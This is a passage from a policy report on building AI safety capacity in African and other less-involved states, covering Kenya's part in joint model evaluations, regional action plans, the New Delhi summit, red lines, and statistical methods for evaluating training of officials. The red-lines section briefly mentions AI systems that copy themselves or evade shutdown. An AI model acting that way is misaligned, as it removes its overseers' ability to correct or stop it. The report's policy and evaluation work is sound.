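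Ireri and colleagues find no distinctively African way for an AI system to become misaligned, because developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs. This counts against a separate African research programme on loss of control. Unfamiliar languages and conditions may still expose faults that tests elsewhere missed, so a Kenyan test could help everyone, including the developer.

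The paper proposes these evaluations without running any, so it can't show that such tests would find severe risks that others miss. A ministry with money for one test should probably examine a system it is about to deploy, because it can act on the result. Tests for severe risk make more sense as a shared project.

### Kenya in the network of safety institutes

Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Kenya was the only African country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

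Sources differ on whether Kenya has an institute. In 2025 Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated one. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues described a Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of computing power reserved for its work. Kenya may have joined first and built the institute later. If so, other states could ask to do the same.

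Kenya's role in the joint tests has grown. In the first half of 2025 its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the models for all ten languages on its own platform. In the July exercise, on AI agents, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other member outside the leading institutes contributed new tasks. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports, but nothing in the published record shows that Kenya ran a model in either exercise.

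Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give a state the power to conduct one. In their 12 African cases, teams that designed tests without controlling the computing and model access achieved partial independence at most. They acknowledge that this follows partly from how they define independence. They also can't tell whether Kenya wanted to run models. There is no record of Canada running any either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation.

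A state can protect itself by negotiating terms before it joins. Adan and colleagues recommend asking for direct access to the models, the lead on at least one part of each exercise (including the scoring), and permission to publish and reuse the results. A mission could make these requests in one letter.

Most less-involved states can't staff an AI safety institute. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, May 2025) proposed something smaller, a temporary working group on AI safety under the Africa AI Council. In another attempt, Eswatini launched a standards centre in October 2026. One of its aims is to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. A neighbouring government should ask what the centre has tested before relying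 on its certificates.

### The African action plan

The most complete regional plan is the one by Segun and colleagues. It has five points:

1. Base AI rules on human rights, with particular attention to people most exposed to economic harm.
2. Create an African AI safety institute to test systems, study risks and advise governments.
3. Teach the public, students and officials about AI and its risks.
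4. Build an early warning system for AI-generated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The starting point is low. A global index found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. That count includes work by universities and charities as well as governments. The data stop in November 2023, so the number may have changed a good deal since then.

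The forum is the easiest point for an adviser to use, because the African Union's 2024 strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security. A diplomat can ask when the conference will take place without asking her government to adopt a new position. The plan gives no costs for its five points, and a continental institute would need a budget and a host before it could hire anyone.

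The fourth point could work against the first. An early warning system would help authorities act quickly against harmful content, but some might use it against their critics. The plan describes a Nigerian request for the power to delete posts. Any state that builds such a system should first decide who may see the warnings and whether a court must approve removals.

There has been some progress. The Global Center on AI Governance, where the plan's lead authors work, lists an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town among its projects for 2025–26. However, Abungu, Kasaon and Shock co-wrote both the action plan and the paper on Africa-centred evaluations, and Adan and Wiaterek helped write the plan before they studied Kenya's role. Their agreement therefore shouldn't count as several independent findings.

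### What came of the New Delhi summit

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. It appeared in the session's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio, the International Innovation Corps and a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

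They announced five projects for the following year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support an incident database
- guidelines for public procurement
- better evaluation methods, applied to AI's effects on work
- tests of AI tools for health workers

The procurement guidelines could be the most useful of these to a small state, because a ministry could copy a clause from them. By February 2027, it will be reasonable to ask the network for a draft.

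AI companies also promised at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks, according to Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, told the same session that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A government can create such a penalty by making the benchmark results a condition of sale.

Decisions by governments are harder to find. One session examined how developing countries could influence AI safety standards by acting together. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post on an Indian government website, says that ministers took part but mentions no agreement among them. Developing countries were still making the complaint behind that session in July. According to Orembo, a delegate from Pakistan said at the Dialogue in Geneva that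 a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and South Africa called for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

### Which states back red lines

It is unclear which less-involved states, if any, back the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Call began as an open letter for individuals and organisations to sign, so a former minister's signature does not commit a government. A state's votes on autonomous weapons are also not evidence of its views on AI systems that copy themselves or evade shutdown.

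The phrase "red lines" also covers different demands. In April 2026 the Global South Alliance, a civil-society coalition, asked the Dialogue to agree on definitions of red lines and consider how moratoria on unacceptable systems would work. It was thinking of AI that threatens human rights and democracy. It also wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and give more weight to existing harms than to hypothetical ones. A government that took this position might ban some kinds of police surveillance and have no view on loss of control over AI.

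An adviser who needs a list of governments that support red lines should build it from those governments' own words. The best sources are their submissions to the Dialogue, their statements in the General Assembly and the declarations of regional groups. Each entry should include a date, a speaker with authority and the exact behaviour the state would prohibit. If a government says it supports red lines but names none, the adviser should list it as undecided.

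A group of states could then start with one prohibition that most of them already accept. They don't have to endorse the whole Call, and some may find it easier to agree on a sentence they write themselves.

### A chain from attendance to retention

A programme that teaches officials needs separate measures of attendance, learning and use. An official may attend a workshop and learn nothing, or learn a great deal and have no chance to use it.

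| Stage | Indicator | False signal |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Share of invited offices whose AI official stays to the end and returns for the next session | A full room of people who don't work on AI |
| Knowledge | Score on an unfamiliar case three months later | Good answers, or high satisfaction, the same afternoon |
| Stated priority | A safety task in the ministry's own work plan, with a date | Strategy language copied from a donor or a neighbour |
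| Action | A decision with a responsible office and either money or legal force | A declaration, a launch or a photograph |
| Retention | A new official finds the file and can carry out the procedure | The original enthusiast is still in post |

In September 2026 policymakers and academics met at Daystar University in Kenya to hear the findings of the International AI Safety Report. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* names one government representative, an official from the ICT Security Directorate. He was helping to prepare the national AI policy, so his attendance may have mattered more than the rest of the audience's, a difference that a headcount would not show.

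The evaluator can easily detect copied language by running a new strategy through text-matching software alongside the African Union's strategy, UNESCO's recommendation and the strategies of neighbouring states. Copying can be a reasonable choice for a small government, since a regional text may be better than anything it would write alone. Copied text becomes evidence that the issue is a priority when the ministry adds an office, a deadline or a budget. To assess speeches with similar care, two people can rate them separately, on a scale like the one Iluobe and Selvan used, and report how often they disagree.

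Declarations are the most common false sign that a government has acted. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed one with the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, setting up a framework for cooperation on responsible AI. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the country was also taking a leading part in a wider AI safety initiative that month. Either could lead to something useful, but an evaluator should record both as stated priorities until there is a published test, a funded post or a binding rule.

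Evaluators should also count a well-reasoned refusal as action. A ministry may study a proposed clause, find that it would drive away the only supplier of a needed service, and reject it. If evaluators count only adoptions, the programme has an incentive to push bad advice.

Retention is hard to judge while the same person holds the job. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, represented the country at the launch of the safety institutes' network and spoke at the New Delhi session. He also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, according to InterMedia, a policy journal. Kenya has other experienced people, including those who co-wrote the joint tests. In a state without such people, the evaluator can ask a deputy to handle an invented incident while the usual official is away.

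### Why 20 ministries are too few

The obvious way to test a programme is to offer it to some ministries, chosen by lottery, and compare them with the rest. Suppose 20% of ministries would take a safety measure within a year anyway, and the programme raises this to 40%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the programme has no effect. The number needed in each group is approximately

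n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.4. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.4, so each group needs 79 ministries, or 82 by a slightly more cautious formula. The two groups together would need about 160 ministries, which is more than the 118 states in the zero row could provide at one ministry per state.

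With 20 ministries in each group, the programme would have to raise the share to about 60% for the same chance of detection (7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.16 = 19.6). Few workshops could plausibly triple the rate of government action, and stricter tests designed for small groups would require an even larger rise.

If the programme doubles the rate, but only to 40%, a trial of this size has roughly a 29% chance of finding a significant effect. A trial that did find one would exaggerate it, because the gap between the groups usually has to reach about six ministries, or 30 percentage points, to count as significant, and the true effect is 20 points.

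Ministries in the same state share a president, a budget and the same news, so surveying another one adds less information than surveying a ministry in a different state. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of ministries per state and *r* measures how alike they are. With four ministries per state and an *r* of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 150 ministries in 38 states.

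### Measuring with small numbers

A test of what officials know gives more information than a yes-or-no record of whether their ministry acted. If a course raises scores by half a standard deviation, or two questions on a 20-question test with a standard deviation of four, detecting the improvement takes about 63 officials in each group. If officials also take a test beforehand, and the two scores correlate at 0.7, about 32 per group are enough. The officials should come from different ministries, because colleagues share answers.

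The questions should cover all three parts of awareness. One might describe a supplier whose system passed its safety tests in English and ask what the official would want to know before using it in Kiswahili. Another could ask which risk in a list matters most to her office, and why. A third could describe an AI agent in a government database and ask which law would let her demand the agent's records. The marker shouldn't know which officials took the course. Higher scores would show that the course taught something, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether anyone used what they learned.

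**Staggering the start creates a comparison group.** An organisation that works with 24 ministries can rarely teach them all at once. It could draw lots to put them in four waves of six, starting three months apart. Just before each later wave starts, it would compare the ministries that have had the course with those still waiting, beginning with six against 18. Every ministry eventually gets the course, which makes the lottery easier to defend than one that leaves half of them with nothing. A major AI incident in the news would affect both groups, so the comparison could largely allow for it.

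The lottery must set the order, because if the keenest ministries go first, their keenness will look like an effect of the course. The method is also better suited to measuring quick results, such as a letter to a supplier, than slow ones, such as a law that takes two years, because the last wave would begin the course long before the first had finished its bill. Even 24 ministries are a small sample, so a modest effect on action could go undetected.

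When decisions are slow and rare, the evaluator can trace each one in detail through documents. Before the programme starts, the organisation writes down which decisions it hopes to influence and what evidence would show that it had failed. It then collects successive drafts, minutes and emails to find out when a clause appeared, who proposed it and whether the ministry had already planned it.

Some evidence should change the evaluator's estimate much more than the rest. Suppose the evaluator first thinks there is a 30% chance that the programme influenced a new contract rule, then finds that the rule contains an unusual phrase from the programme's template. The evaluator judges that the phrase would appear 60% of the time if the programme had an influence and 5% of the time if it didn't. Multiplying the initial odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43, by 60 ÷ 5 gives odds of about 5.1 to 1, which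 raises the chance to about 84%.

If the phrase were instead "safe, secure and trustworthy", which governments use very often, it might appear 70% of the time with the programme's influence and 60% without it. The chance that the programme had influence would then rise only from 30% to 33%. All these percentages are judgements, and writing them down lets a sceptic dispute them one at a time.

Public collections of policies help with dates and wording. The OECD's Policy Navigator covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, but many less-involved states may be missing. An entry's date can also be later than the decision. For example, Kenya's contact point added the country's AI strategy for 2025–2030 in April 2026. The evaluator should therefore ask the ministry for the drafts. The evaluator should also interview at least one person who opposed the decision, since supporters may credit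 the programme out of politeness.
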